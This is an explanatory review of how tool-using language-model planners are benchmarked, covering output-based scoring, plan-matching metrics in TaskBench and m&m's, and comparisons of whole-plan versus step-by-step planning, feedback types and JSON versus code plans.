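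### How the tools limit the score

If an agent runs the right restoration models in the worse of the two orders that Ge and colleagues compared, the mistake affects the output score but wouldn't show up in a simple list of the tools it chose.

Order probably matters because each restorer changes the picture the next one receives. A colouriser that runs early has to guess colours from a picture that is still speckled or blurred, and the later tools then process those guesses. But Ge and colleagues tried only two of the 24 possible orders, on one photograph, so their demonstration doesn't show how often order matters or whether the order that worked better here would be best for other photographs.

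Their other demonstration is a bigger problem for the benchmark. A proven sequence of restoration tools did badly on images from a different source. The plan hadn't changed, so any drop in the score came from the tools.

OpenAGI reduces this problem by using familiar datasets but doesn't remove it, because restorers in a chain work on images that other models have already altered, and those may differ from anything in their training data. Weak tools can also narrow the gap between planners' scores. If the colouriser performs badly on a set of photographs, a planner that correctly calls it may score hardly better than one that omits it, and could even score worse.

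### Agreement with human judgement

A similarity score is useful to the extent that it agrees with human judgments of the output. Ge and colleagues cited earlier evidence that CLIP Score and BERT Score correlate strongly with human ratings, but studies from 2025 and 2026 are less favourable, especially for images.

Hessel and colleagues designed CLIP Score to judge captions, and it does that reasonably well. When one noun in a correct caption was swapped for a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the correct caption scored higher in 87% of cases. *VCRScore* (2025) reports correlations of 0.51 and 0.65 between CLIP Score and human ratings of captions on two datasets.

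OpenAGI uses the score in the opposite direction, to judge a picture generated from a given text. The score seems to agree less with human judgement there. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.4 between CLIP similarity and people's ratings of how well generated pictures followed their prompts. Different people's ratings correlated with each other at about 0.7, which is a fairer standard than a perfect correlation of 1. In *Align Beyond Prompts* (2025), where a good picture requires knowledge that the prompt doesn't state, CLIP Score had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with human judgement, the lowest of the metrics compared.

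*Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a study of cultural bias in image generators, has the most relevant result for chains of image tools. When models edited the same picture five times in succession, people's ratings of quality fell by 44% on average, while CLIP Score rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 on the study's scale. Apparently, a picture can keep its subject, and therefore still match a text, while losing much of its quality. OpenAGI doesn't use CLIP Score for restored images, but ViT Score also compares embeddings of whole pictures and could miss the same kind of decline. These studies don't test ViT Score, so its agreement with human judgement remains an open question.

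*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared automatic metrics with human ratings on translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. BERT Score had the strongest correlation, at 0.75, though the sample was small. All the automatic metrics compressed the range of quality, so very bad translations scored only somewhat lower than good ones. COMET, for example, gave 73% to a translation that human raters had scored at zero.

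*JUDGEBERT* (2025) tested whether metrics could detect when a reworded legal text kept its meaning. BERT Score again did well relative to the other metrics, with the second-highest correlation. But nearly all the metrics, including BERT Score, regularly scored texts higher than people did, which is more harmful than scoring them too low when the purpose is to catch bad outputs.

*What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for continuing stories across several media, compares 32 system configurations. BERT Score again covered a narrow range, from 8.02 to 9.08 on a scale of 0 to 10, while scores from language models acting as judges ran from 3.30 to 9.39. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70, but because the judges were models, this is not direct evidence about human opinion. The benchmark keeps both measures because BERT Score tests closeness to a reference text,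 while the judges assess whether the story makes sense and meets the stated conditions.

Results also vary with the task. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of text metrics, found that correlations with human judgement were often inconsistent across datasets and validation methods. The good result for translation is therefore only limited evidence that BERT Score suits OpenAGI's text tasks, many of which end in a class label or a short answer. If the correct sentiment label is "positive", an answer of "negative" is wrong, but it may still score well because the two words appear in similar contexts and may get similar embeddings. An exact match that also accepted synonyms would be a safer test for such outputs.

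### Tracing a poor result

A high score across 100 varied samples is good evidence that the whole process worked on that task, meaning that the planner chose usable tools, the parser read the plan well enough, and the expert models could work with one another's outputs.

A low score is much harder to interpret, because different failures can produce the same output. Suppose the task is to label a noisy, grey photograph of an umbrella in German, and the system returns "Lampe". The planner may have left out the denoiser, or the parser may have dropped it from the plan. The classifier may also have mistaken the umbrella for a lamp even though the image was restored well.

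A plan with a mistake can also produce a correct answer. If the classifier recognises the umbrella despite the noise, a plan with no denoiser returns "Regenschirm" and gets the same score as a complete plan. The planner may have correctly left out an unnecessary step, or it may have missed the noise and succeeded by luck. To find out whether the denoiser affected the answer, a researcher would have to run the plan with and without it on the same images.

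Running a hand-written plan on those images would help separate the effect of planning from the effect of tool quality. If the hand-written plan scored 0.70 and the planner's scored 0.68, better planning could add little unless the hand-written plan was poor. If the planner's plan scored 0.30, most of the loss would come from the plan or from how the parser read it. This comparison takes extra computing time, since each additional plan must run on all 100 samples, and it requires the reference plans that output scoring was meant to avoid.

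## Scoring the plan without running it

Comparing the planner's written plan with a reference plan avoids many difficulties of scoring a finished picture or sentence, because no tool has to run. It also shows whether the planner chose the wrong tools or connected the right ones badly. But every request needs a reference plan, and a planner that solves the task another way may score lower.

### What the planner has to decide

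Suppose a user uploads a noisy, grey photograph and asks for a one-word German label for the main object. The planner must first decide whether it needs tools, since a model that accepts images might be able to answer directly. If it does need tools, it must choose them, for example a classifier rather than a captioner, because the user wants one word. It must then decide what input each tool gets, so that the classifier receives the restored photograph. Finally, it must set parameters such as the translator's target language.

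A mistake in one decision tends to cause mistakes in the next. A planner that wrongly picks the captioner will also get the captioner's connections wrong, and any settings it gives the captioner won't count.

### How TaskBench writes its requests

*TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) tests the last three of these decisions with 17,331 requests and a reference plan for each. Most of the team had also worked on HuggingGPT. They began with three tool graphs.

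| Tool set | Tools | Connections | Share of all ordered pairs | Meaning of a connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 23 | 225 | 44% | The first tool's output type matches the second's input type |
| Multimedia | 40 | 449 | 29% | The same |
| Daily life | 40 | 1,560 | 100% | The first tool can come before the second |

The Hugging Face tools are types of expert model. The multimedia set is broader and includes file downloaders and video editors. The daily-life set covers services such as shopping and web search. Shen and colleagues wrote only documentation for the daily-life tools, so nobody could run a plan that uses them.

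Software samples part of a graph, which can be a single tool, a chain or a branching plan, with up to ten tools. GPT-4 receives those tools and their connections, then writes a request that would need them, along with a list of steps and a complete plan with settings. The prompt limits each plan to one use of each tool and requires stand-in file names such as "example.jpg" for any picture, sound or video.

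In the same response, GPT-4 has to criticise its own work as a strict teacher. A simple program then checks that the plan has the same tools and connections as the sampled piece. On average, the program removed 15% of the samples and the model's criticism removed 23%. After people revised and filtered the rest, 60% to 63% remained in each set.

One finished request is to download an audio file from a web address, reduce its background noise, add 50% reverb and join it to a second file. Its reference plan chains four tools: a downloader, a noise reducer, an effects tool and a splicer.

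### Scoring one small plan

Suppose the reference plan for the German label is denoise → colourise → classify → translate, and the planner writes denoise → colourise → caption. The planner's version has one wrong tool (the captioner) and one wrong connection (from the colouriser to the captioner), and it lacks a translator.

Precision is the share of the planner's choices that appear in the reference plan. Recall is the share of the reference plan that the planner included. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, as in BERT Score.

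Tool F1 applies this to the tools, and Edge F1 applies it to the connections. A connection counts only if both of its ends and its direction match.

| | In the planner's plan | In the reference plan | In both | Precision | Recall | F1 (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/4 | 57.1 |
| Connections | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 40.0 |

Tool F1 doesn't depend on the order of the tools. If the planner had put the colouriser before the denoiser, its tool F1 would still be 57.1, but its edge F1 would drop to 0.

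Normalised edit distance, which TaskBench uses only for chains, counts the changes needed to correct the plan, so lower is better. Here, replacing the captioner with the classifier and adding the translator makes two changes. Dividing by the length of the longer chain, a common way to normalise, gives 2/4, or 50 on a scale of 0 to 100.

TaskBench scores parameter settings with two further F1 measures. One compares each tool and parameter name with the reference, and the other also compares the parameter's value. A planner that called the translator but wrongly set the target language to French would get credit for that setting only on the first measure.

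Later papers have added stricter and looser measures. *GNNVerifier* (2026) reports the share of plans whose tools and connections all match the reference, so the example would count as a failure. *GRAFT* (2026) measures the share of the planner's connections that exist anywhere in the tool graph. The example would score 100% on this measure because a captioner can accept a colouriser's output.

### The results from 2023

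Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a range of other models, all of them now superseded.

| Tool set | Planner | Tool F1 | Edge F1 | Parameter names | Names and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | GPT-4 | 81.54 | 54.70 | 77.31 | 60.86 |
| Hugging Face | GPT-3.5 | 69.49 | 33.36 | 55.88 | 36.32 |
| Multimedia | GPT-4 | 90.90 | 69.27 | 87.06 | 72.31 |
| Multimedia | GPT-3.5 | 72.83 | 44.02 | 65.91 | 40.80 |
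| Daily life | GPT-4 | 96.91 | 80.53 | 97.02 | 71.14 |
| Daily life | GPT-3.5 | 85.37 | 60.67 | 81.97 | 55.66 |

GPT-4 led on every measure in the table, and both planners did worse on connections than on tools in all three sets.

GPT-4's edit distances on chains were 39.70 for Hugging Face, 28.93 for multimedia and 38.69 for daily life. The daily life figure is puzzling because GPT-4 had a tool F1 of 97.06 and an edge F1 of 83.47 on the same chains, which should leave little to correct. Shen and colleagues may have calculated the distance differently from the example above.

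Longer plans were much less likely to be completely right. GPT-4 matched the whole reference plan for 96% of single-tool requests, 60% of those with three tools, 42% with five and 25% with eight. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the more intricate links in larger plans. But longer plans may mostly just give GPT-4 more chances to make a mistake. If it had an 85% chance of handling each tool correctly, whatever the plan's length, it would match 61% of plans with three tools, 44% with five and 27% with eight.

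### Why connections are harder than tools

Edge F1 is lower than tool F1 partly because a connection can match only if the tools at both ends do, so one wrong tool in the middle of a chain makes two connections wrong. On Hugging Face chains, GPT-4's tool F1 was 80.79. If its mistakes were independent, both ends of a connection would be right about 65% of the time (0.81 × 0.81). Its actual edge F1 was 55.73. For multimedia chains, the same estimate gives 80%, and the actual edge F1 was 69.29. Wrong tools may therefore explain more than half of the lost connections, and the rest would come from joining the right tools in the wrong way.

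Some connections scored as wrong probably do no harm. In the daily-life graph, any tool can come before any other, so the input and output types don't indicate the order. If someone asks for a restaurant booking and a taxi, either could reasonably come first. On branching daily-life plans, GPT-4 had a tool F1 of 96.41 but an edge F1 of only 42.01, which suggests that it usually chose the right tools and often differed from the reference only in how it linked them.

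Edge scores on the daily-life set were also unstable. In the main test, GPT-4 had an edge F1 of 80.53 and the older text-davinci-003 had 54.90. In a separate test with two worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 led by 72.37 to 52.49, although the two models' tool scores were almost equal. A real difference in planning ability should not reverse like this, so the daily-life edge scores deserve less weight than those for the other two sets.

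### How good the requests and reference plans are

Three experts rated 50 TaskBench samples from 1 to 5. They also rated samples from two simpler methods. In one method, GPT-4 received the tools without their connections, and in the other it chose the tools itself, with no graph.

| Method | Naturalness | Complexity | Fit between plan and request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and connections | 3.89 | 4.01 | 3.66 |
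| Tools only | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.62 |
| No graph | 2.18 | 2.01 | 3.64 |

The graph clearly made the requests more natural and more complex, but it made almost no difference to how well the plan fitted the request, which matters most for scoring. That fit was rated 3.66 out of 5, only a moderate score for plans used as the answer key.

Shen and colleagues also inspected 148 random samples and found faults in 18 of them (12%). Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 18%. One faulty sample is a request to summarize a long text that isn't included. Another is a request to find articles on climate change, analyze their sentiment and translate any that are not in English. Its reference plan sends the output of the sentiment tool to the translator, so a planner that sensibly translated the articles instead would lose points.

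Even a sample that Shen and colleagues print to show their method's strength has a problem. The sampled tools include a style-transfer tool, which redraws one image in the style of another, and the request supplies a picture as a style reference. But the finished plan omits that tool and gives the reference picture to the colouriser.

With an error rate like this, a perfect planner could not score 100, and small differences between strong planners mean little, though large differences should still be meaningful. Shen and colleagues compared the benchmark's ranking of models with a human ranking and report an average Kendall's τ of 0.89 and Spearman's ρ of 0.78, where 1 means an identical order. The two labels are probably swapped. For multimedia tools, the reported τ is 0.83 and ρ is only 0.62, but without ties a τ of 0.83 would require a ρ of at least about 0.75. The agreement is good either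 way, but the models ranged from GPT-4 to small open models that scored far lower, which makes them easy to rank.

### When the picture decides which tool fits

In TaskBench, the planner has to choose tools from the wording of the request alone, but real requests are often less explicit. *MLLM-Tool* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test in which the right tool can depend on an attached picture or sound. For example, a request might ask for a photo of a chef in a kitchen based on an attached image. The planner needs a generator that follows poses if the image shows a human pose, and a different generator if the image is a map of surface directions.

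They started from 263,945 models on Hugging Face and kept 932 with good documentation. GPT-4 wrote 20 requests for each and people kept 10, then looked for images, videos and recordings to match. The team sorted the ambiguous requests into five types:

- **Domain:** separating the parts of an image may take one model for medical scans and another for clothing.
- **Category:** the right classifier depends on whether the object is common, specialised or rare.
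- **Quality:** "improve this picture" could mean removing fog, rain or blur.
- **Input condition:** an image generator may expect a pose, a sketch or something else.
- **Other cases:** for instance, a speech recogniser has to suit the language in the recording.

Many requests have several accepted answers, and any of them counts as correct. This removes one objection to reference plans, at least for single tools, but the test doesn't cover the order of tools or the connections between them.

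The best planner, a version of Vicuna-13B trained on this dataset, chose an accepted model for 88.19% of test requests. Without the component that processes images, video and sound, it did so for 69.21%. This comparison understates how much the component helps on requests that include such input, because 61% of the test requests are text only. If accuracy on the text-only requests stayed the same, accuracy on the rest must have fallen from about 91% to about 42%.

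The planner scored lowest on category ambiguity (66.67%) and about 97% on both quality and input-condition ambiguity. Choosing between two classifiers requires knowing which labels each can give, whereas a quality problem such as fog is visible in the photograph. The planner also did better on requests with several accepted answers (92.58%) than on those with one (77.26%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the way they prepared the training data caused this, though having more accepted answers must also help.

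GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse than the trained Vicuna on a sample of 80 requests. Their best results were 45% on text requests and 32.5% on requests with an image, against Vicuna's 87.5% and 85%. The comparison favours Vicuna because it had seen all 932 tools in training, while the commercial models had only short descriptions and at most a few examples. The gap is therefore better evidence of the value of knowing the tools than of general planning ability. All three commercial models are also now old.

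### Choosing from larger inventories

*Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced EmbodiedToolBench, which tests the planner's decisions separately. Its 112 tools for robots include object detectors, depth estimators and grasp planners. The benchmark has 100 samples for each of four skills: recognising that a tool is necessary, selecting one, using one, and putting several in order.

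| Planner | Is a tool needed? (accuracy) | Right tool out of four | Exact set of tools for a chain | Required tools included | Required order kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 63% | 71% | 97% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 62% | 43% | 99% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 74% | 50% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63% | 67% | 44% | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48% | 49% | 46% | 92% | 87% |

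By the measure in the first column, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as a planner that always calls a tool. Zhou and colleagues describe an even split between situations that need a tool and situations that don't, but their published precision and recall imply that about 62% need one. A planner that always called a tool would then be right about 62% of the time and have an F1 of about 0.76, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

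Each selection question offers only four tools, so random guessing would score 25%. At least two of the three wrong options come from the same category as the right one, and the designers checked that none of the three would work in the situation. For chains, too, the planner chooses from a list of the required tools and some distractors, so neither test measures how well a planner would search the full inventory of 112 tools.

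Every planner wrote valid tool calls 94% to 96% of the time. Choosing the right next action from the tool's output was much harder. GPT-5 did best at 74%, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 4%. Scoring a plan written in advance can't reveal this kind of failure.

In the chain results, GPT-5 included nearly all the required tools and kept nearly all the required orders, but it matched the exact set of tools far less often than the older GPT-4o because it added tools that the reference plan leaves out. The reference is the smallest set that does the job, and the designers deliberately offered tools that would work but were unnecessary. The exact-match score counts any extra tool as a failure. An extra tool takes time and might introduce an error, but it could also be a reasonable precaution, such as a second look at an object.

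Putting tools in the right order also looks much easier here than in TaskBench. Seven of the eight planners tested kept at least 87% of the required orders, and the other kept 85%. The measure checks only whether one tool comes before another where that matters, while TaskBench's edge F1 would also penalise a harmless tool placed between them. The tools and models differ too, but TaskBench's edge scores are probably low partly because its measure is stricter.

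### More recent planners

Researchers still use TaskBench in 2026, though often to compare planning methods on older models. *GNNVerifier* reports results with GPT-4o. *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses CodeLlama and Vicuna models from 2023.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how well newer models plan. It evaluates complete plans from 12 models on 1,109 tasks, some with images or video. A language model judges whether each plan is logical, can run and meets every requirement. The judge can consult a reference, but workable alternatives do not count as errors.

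GPT-5 wrote a correct plan for 74.5% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro for 71.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 64.1% and GPT-4o for 19.5%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other three from 2025, so planning improved a lot in a short time. Newer models have since replaced the leaders, so these scores are probably too low for the best planners at the end of 2026.

Irrelevant tools made even strong models plan less accurately. On a smaller group of tasks, Sun and colleagues added two to ten tools that resembled the useful ones. GPT-5's share of correct plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 79.3% to 67.0%. The losses were much smaller when the planner chose only its next few steps after reading earlier results, with GPT-5 falling from 85.3% to 78.7%.

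They also tested models on tasks with no solution. TaskBench can't include such tasks because every request in it is built from a working plan. When a necessary tool was missing, GPT-5 correctly declined 75% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 16% of the time.

### Problems with working backwards

Writing the request from the plan guarantees that a suitable plan exists, but it also tends to put the plan into the request. OpenAGI's task descriptions do much the same by listing the defects. The audio request in TaskBench mentions the download, the noise, the reverb and the joining of the files in the same order as the reference plan, so a planner can match each phrase to a tool. TaskBench tests how well a model turns explicit instructions into a formal plan, and is a much weaker test of how well it breaks down a vague goal.

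GPT-4 may also have had an advantage as a planner because it wrote the requests and reference plans. A model is likely to follow its own phrasing and habits easily. Human checks reduce this risk but don't remove it, and Shen and colleagues didn't test requests written by another model.

The stand-in files give a planner only the name "example.jpg", so it can't check whether a photograph is noisy or whether a restoration step is unnecessary. A planner also earns credit for a correct parameter value by copying that name into the plan, so the parameter score partly measures copying.

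Zhao and colleagues later widened the range of plans in the three TaskBench sets by adding requests that involve merging branches and loops, such as checking a result and correcting it. They too fixed the structure first and then had a language model write a request for it.

The most serious problem is that one request can have several good plans. In one TaskBench case, GPT-3.5 left out the audio downloader and gave the web address directly to the noise reducer. The benchmark counts this as a missing tool. The plan would work if the noise reducer could open web addresses, but only running it would show whether it can. Ma and colleagues accept some alternative tools for this reason. *ToolLIFT* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that independent steps can go in any order, and it trains its planner with a reward for including the right functions, without requiring the reference order.

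The *Agent Planning Benchmark* uses a model as a judge, which can accept alternative plans that nobody listed beforehand. But the model's judgments may be wrong, and they can change when its developer updates it. Tool F1 always gives the same plan the same score, and anyone can check the calculation by hand.

### What plan scoring gains

Plan scoring also takes very little compute. TaskBench needs one response from the planner for each request, and a short program scores it. OpenAGI runs every plan on 100 samples, and without that step a researcher can test planners on thousands of different problems.

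Scoring the plan separates planning mistakes from tool failures, which an output score mixes together. A planner with a high tool F1 and a low edge F1 mostly chooses the right tools but often connects them incorrectly, so it needs a different fix from one that often chooses the wrong tools.

Sun and colleagues tested how much a better plan improves the result. Three models each wrote plans for 400 tasks in two simulated environments, revised them once after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro, and carried out both versions under the same conditions. In the first environment, GPT-4o's share of correct plans rose from 61.5% to 84.5%, but its execution score rose only from 79.2 to 83.3 out of 100. In the second, its share of correct plans rose from 35% to 65.5% and its average reward from 0.56 to 0.63. The other two models also improved on both measures, and again the plans improved far more than the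 results.

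## Running plans that people have checked

In m&m's, every request comes with a real input, working tools and a reference plan that three people approved. Ma and colleagues built it because TaskBench has reference plans but no real files, while other tests run plans but have no correct plan to compare them with. Researchers can run the reference plan on the same input as the planner's plan to help tell whether a poor result comes from the planner or from a tool.

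### From 4,427 generated tasks to 882

The benchmark has 33 tools. Thirteen are machine-learning models, such as an image classifier and a speech recogniser. Eleven are image functions, which crop a picture, blur its background or count the objects in it. Nine are free public services, such as weather forecasts and Wikipedia search.

Software samples a sequence of one to three tools whose types match, then picks a suitable input for the first tool from one of 11 existing datasets. An image classifier, for instance, gets a photograph from ImageNet. For each combination of tools and input, GPT-4 writes two requests that must sound natural and not name the tools.

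A simple program then writes the reference plan, which prevents invented steps. In TaskBench, GPT-4 wrote the plan. Here, GPT-4 only rewords the prompts for the text and image generators to suit the request. In one task, a user wants to learn about a piece of clothing in a photograph. The reference plan runs the image classifier, which returns "kimono", and then searches Wikipedia for that word.

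Three computer science students judged whether each plan would solve its request perfectly. Ma and colleagues kept only the plans that all three approved, and then filtered those twice more.

| Stage | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by software and GPT-4 | | 4,427 |
| Approved by all three annotators | 2,862 | 1,565 |
| Gave good results when run | 349 | 1,216 |
| Thinned out to reduce the share of image generation | 334 | 882 |

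On average, two annotators gave the same verdict on 75.75% of the plans. Two people who each approved half the plans at random would agree about 50% of the time, so the agreement is only moderate.

The figure also implies how often all three annotators agreed. With three yes-or-no votes, either all three pairs agree or exactly one does. If u is the share of unanimous verdicts, then u + (1 − u)/3 = 0.7575, so u ≈ 0.64. The annotators all approved 35% of the plans, so they must have all rejected about 28% and disagreed on the other 36%.

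Whether a plan solves a request is often a matter of opinion, even among specialists. Keeping only the plans that every annotator approved makes the reference plans more trustworthy, but it probably also makes the benchmark easier, because annotators are more likely to disagree about ambiguous requests.

The 349 plans with poor results are 22% of those that all three people had approved. In many of them, a tool in the middle of the sequence returned something wrong or empty. A test that scored only the output would have counted these failures as planning errors. Removing these plans makes the remaining tasks a fairer test of planning, but m&m's therefore reveals little about how well planners handle unreliable tools.

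### A plan can run and still be wrong

Besides tool F1, Ma and colleagues used a similar score that also checks the names of each tool's inputs. Their third main measure, the pass rate, is the share of plans that run without an error, whether or not the result is right.

Suppose a planner answers the clothing request with a text reader followed by a Wikipedia search. The text reader takes an image and returns any words it finds, so the types match. If a bakery sign is behind the person in the kimono, the search returns an article about bakeries. Both tools run without error, so the plan counts as a pass, although its tool F1 is only 50 and the answer is useless.

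GPT-4o had the highest tool F1, at 89.28, and a pass rate of 96.37%. For these scores, models wrote whole plans in a structured format and received error messages only when software couldn't read the plan. Under the same conditions, GPT-4 had a pass rate of 97.73% but chose exactly the reference tools in the right order for only 70.63% of requests.

When people judged the final results of 85 tasks, GPT-4's plans succeeded 70% of the time. On another 210 tasks, GPT-4 averaged 60.51 out of 100 in an automatic comparison. That comparison measures similarity to the reference plan's output, so a good but different answer can score low. Still, both results are far below the pass rate, and many of the plans that ran clearly did not do what the user wanted.

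### Planning everything at once or one step at a time

The experiment tested 10 language models from 2023 and 2024 under two conditions. In one, the model wrote the whole plan before any tool ran. In the other, it chose one tool at a time and received a message about that step before choosing the next.

Every model had a higher tool F1 when it planned everything at once, and every model except Gemini-pro had a higher pass rate. GPT-3.5 had the largest gain, at 21.8 points. The gaps were smaller for stronger models such as GPT-4.

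Ma and colleagues found the cause by reading the models' outputs. Models tended to stop after receiving a message that a step had succeeded, even if they had not finished the request. For the kimono photograph, a model might run the classifier, receive a success message and stop without searching Wikipedia.

If this explanation is right, step-by-step planning should do little harm when a task needs only one tool. The share of plans with exactly the right tools in the right order fits that prediction well.

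| Tools needed | GPT-3.5, all at once | GPT-3.5, step by step | GPT-4, all at once | GPT-4, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | 67.1% | 78.6% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 73.0% | 28.9% | 80.5% | 70.4% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 11.8% | 67.4% | 57.1% |

GPT-4 did slightly better step by step on single-tool tasks, but the difference was only four tasks out of 70.

The prompts may account for part of the gap. Only the whole-plan prompt included an instruction that the tools had to resolve the request perfectly, which might well have discouraged the model from stopping early. The tasks also favour planning ahead, because software fixed each sequence of tools in advance and no choice of tool depends on an earlier result.

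Tests with newer models show a much smaller difference. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on questions about databases of facts and Wikipedia articles, using nearly identical prompts. The whole-plan agent rewrote the rest of its plan only when a tool failed. GPT-5-mini was about equally accurate either way on all five sets of questions. On one set, it answered 90.1% correctly with whole plans and 91.2% step by step.

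There were exceptions in both directions. Gemini-3-Flash scored 84.5% with whole plans and 69.1% step by step on one set, while Qwen3-235B scored 51.7% and 61.5% on another. The clearest advantage of whole plans was that they generally needed only a third to a half as many tokens.

Some step-by-step agents using newer models failed by repeating the same unsuccessful call, rather than by stopping too soon as older ones had. On the Wikipedia questions, Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical call in 45.5% of tasks when it worked step by step and in 5.9% when it planned ahead.

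Sun and colleagues' results appear to show the opposite, but their test of single steps supplied a partial run and asked for only the next action. On 300 matched tasks, 12 models chose a correct next step 76% of the time on average but wrote a correct whole plan only 42% of the time. For GPT-5, the figures were 87% and 80%. An agent working alone has to make every choice itself. If GPT-5 were right 87% of the time at each step and never recovered from a mistake, it would complete five steps correctly only about half the time.

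Agents also ran from start to finish, with and without a written plan. Writing a plan first improved five of the six results, most of them only slightly. GPT-4o's score in one environment rose from 76.3 to 79.2 out of 100, while Qwen3-VL-235B's fell from 80.7 to 79.1.

Two more specialised studies also disagree with each other. In *Beyond ReAct* (2025), a model trained to write a complete branching plan in one pass scored highest among the open models on a tool-use benchmark and needed the fewest steps. *Embo-Harness* (2026) tested GPT-6-generation models on robot manipulation, where a separate planning stage took more time without improving results.

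The large gap in m&m's therefore probably reflects a weakness of older models more than a general advantage of planning ahead. When the steps are predictable, whole plans now seem about as accurate as step-by-step planning and are usually cheaper. Step-by-step planning makes more sense when a result determines what to do next, such as when an agent has to check whether a restored photograph is still blurred. None of these newer studies focuses on chains of expert image models, so the comparison remains open for the kind of tasks in m&m's.

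### What feedback improves

Ma and colleagues gave planners three kinds of feedback. Parsing feedback reports that software could not read the plan. Verification feedback reports a nonexistent tool, a connection with mismatched types or a wrong input name. Execution feedback is the tool's output or its error message.

The table compares whole plans made with parsing feedback alone and with verification feedback added.

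| Planner | Tool F1 before | Tool F1 after | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 29.8 | 26.8 | 28.2% | 46.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 42.3 | 38.8 | 38.1% | 68.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 54.4 | 54.1 | 31.5% | 71.3% |
| Gemini-pro | 69.4 | 70.6 | 77.3% | 90.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 89.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4o | 89.3 | 89.1 | 96.4% | 99.0% |

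Weak models gained the most in pass rate, partly because they had the most errors to fix. None of the messages indicated whether a tool suited the request, so there was no reason for tool choice to improve. The difference was clearest for Llama-2-70B, whose pass rate more than doubled while its tool F1 hardly changed.

Tool choice sometimes got slightly worse because models changed more than they needed to. A model told to repair one faulty step might also replace or remove a correct tool. In the kimono task, a planner that had used the wrong input name for the Wikipedia search might fix the name but also replace the classifier with the text reader. The plan would then run, but give a worse answer than if the planner had fixed only the name.

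Verification often helped models get input names right more than execution did, because it identified the exact mistake. Error messages from failed tools can be vague, and they sometimes led the model to make a wrong correction. Feedback also takes time and tokens. With verification, Llama-2-7B averaged 2.2 exchanges per task, up from 1.1, and read more than three times as many tokens, while GPT-4 rarely needed a second attempt.

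A higher pass rate didn't always bring better results. For GPT-4, the automatic score for final outputs was 60.51 with parsing feedback alone and 61.73 with all three kinds of feedback. In the human evaluation, the figures were 70% and 64%, but with only 85 tasks, this drop could easily be due to chance.

Later models can also replace correct choices with wrong ones when they revise. Sun and colleagues asked six open models to review their own choice of next step without a list of common errors. Five became less accurate, with Qwen3-VL-235B falling from 78% to 67%. When a separate critic reviewed the step instead, five improved and one stayed the same. Self-review worked better on whole plans, where five of the six models improved, perhaps because their first drafts had far more mistakes.

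### JSON or Python code

A planner can write its plan as JSON, a text format with named fields, or as a Python program that calls the tools. For the clothing request, a JSON plan has one entry for the classifier and one for the search, and the search entry has a placeholder for the classifier's answer. A Python plan stores the answer in a variable and passes it to the search function.

Plans in JSON and in code had tool F1 scores within 3 points of each other for every model except Llama-2-7B, but code led to much lower pass rates. A common mistake was mishandling a tool's output. The classifier returns a small record containing the word "kimono", and the program has to extract the word before searching for it. Models made this mistake less often in JSON, which leaves less freedom in how to write the plan. The gap in pass rate was smaller for CodeLlama models, which had extra training on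 code.

The format also affected the final results. GPT-4 scored 60.51 with JSON and 54.49 with code in the automatic comparison, and 70% with JSON and 61% with code in the human comparison.

This finding no longer holds for most models. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 function-calling tasks, and code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the models.

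| Model | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |

The three models that did worse with code all wrote the symbol for a line break instead of starting a new line, so any program longer than one line failed. Patel and colleagues attribute the improvement to newer generations of models, but a model's age doesn't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, made the same mistake.

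Their test also could not reveal the mistake common in m&m's. Its functions only return the inputs they receive, so a program never has to extract a real answer from one tool and pass it to another. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) measured task success instead. Code raised it by 13 points for a Qwen model and 19 for a Nemotron model, but the gain for a Gemma model was too small to be certain. Code also cut token use by 70% to 90%. Given these results, the advice to prefer JSON probably no longer applies to strong models.

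### How much alternative plans matter

Ma and colleagues also measured how often planners lose points for plans that differ from the reference plan but work just as well. They looked for substitutes for every tool, by type and by function, and people checked the candidates.

In the earlier example of an image classifier followed by a text generator, they approved three substitutes for the classifier (captioning, visual question answering and object detection) and none for the text generator. The first step therefore has four possible tools and the second has one, giving 4 × 1 = 4 acceptable plans, the original and three alternatives. If the text generator had one substitute, there would be 4 × 2 = 8.

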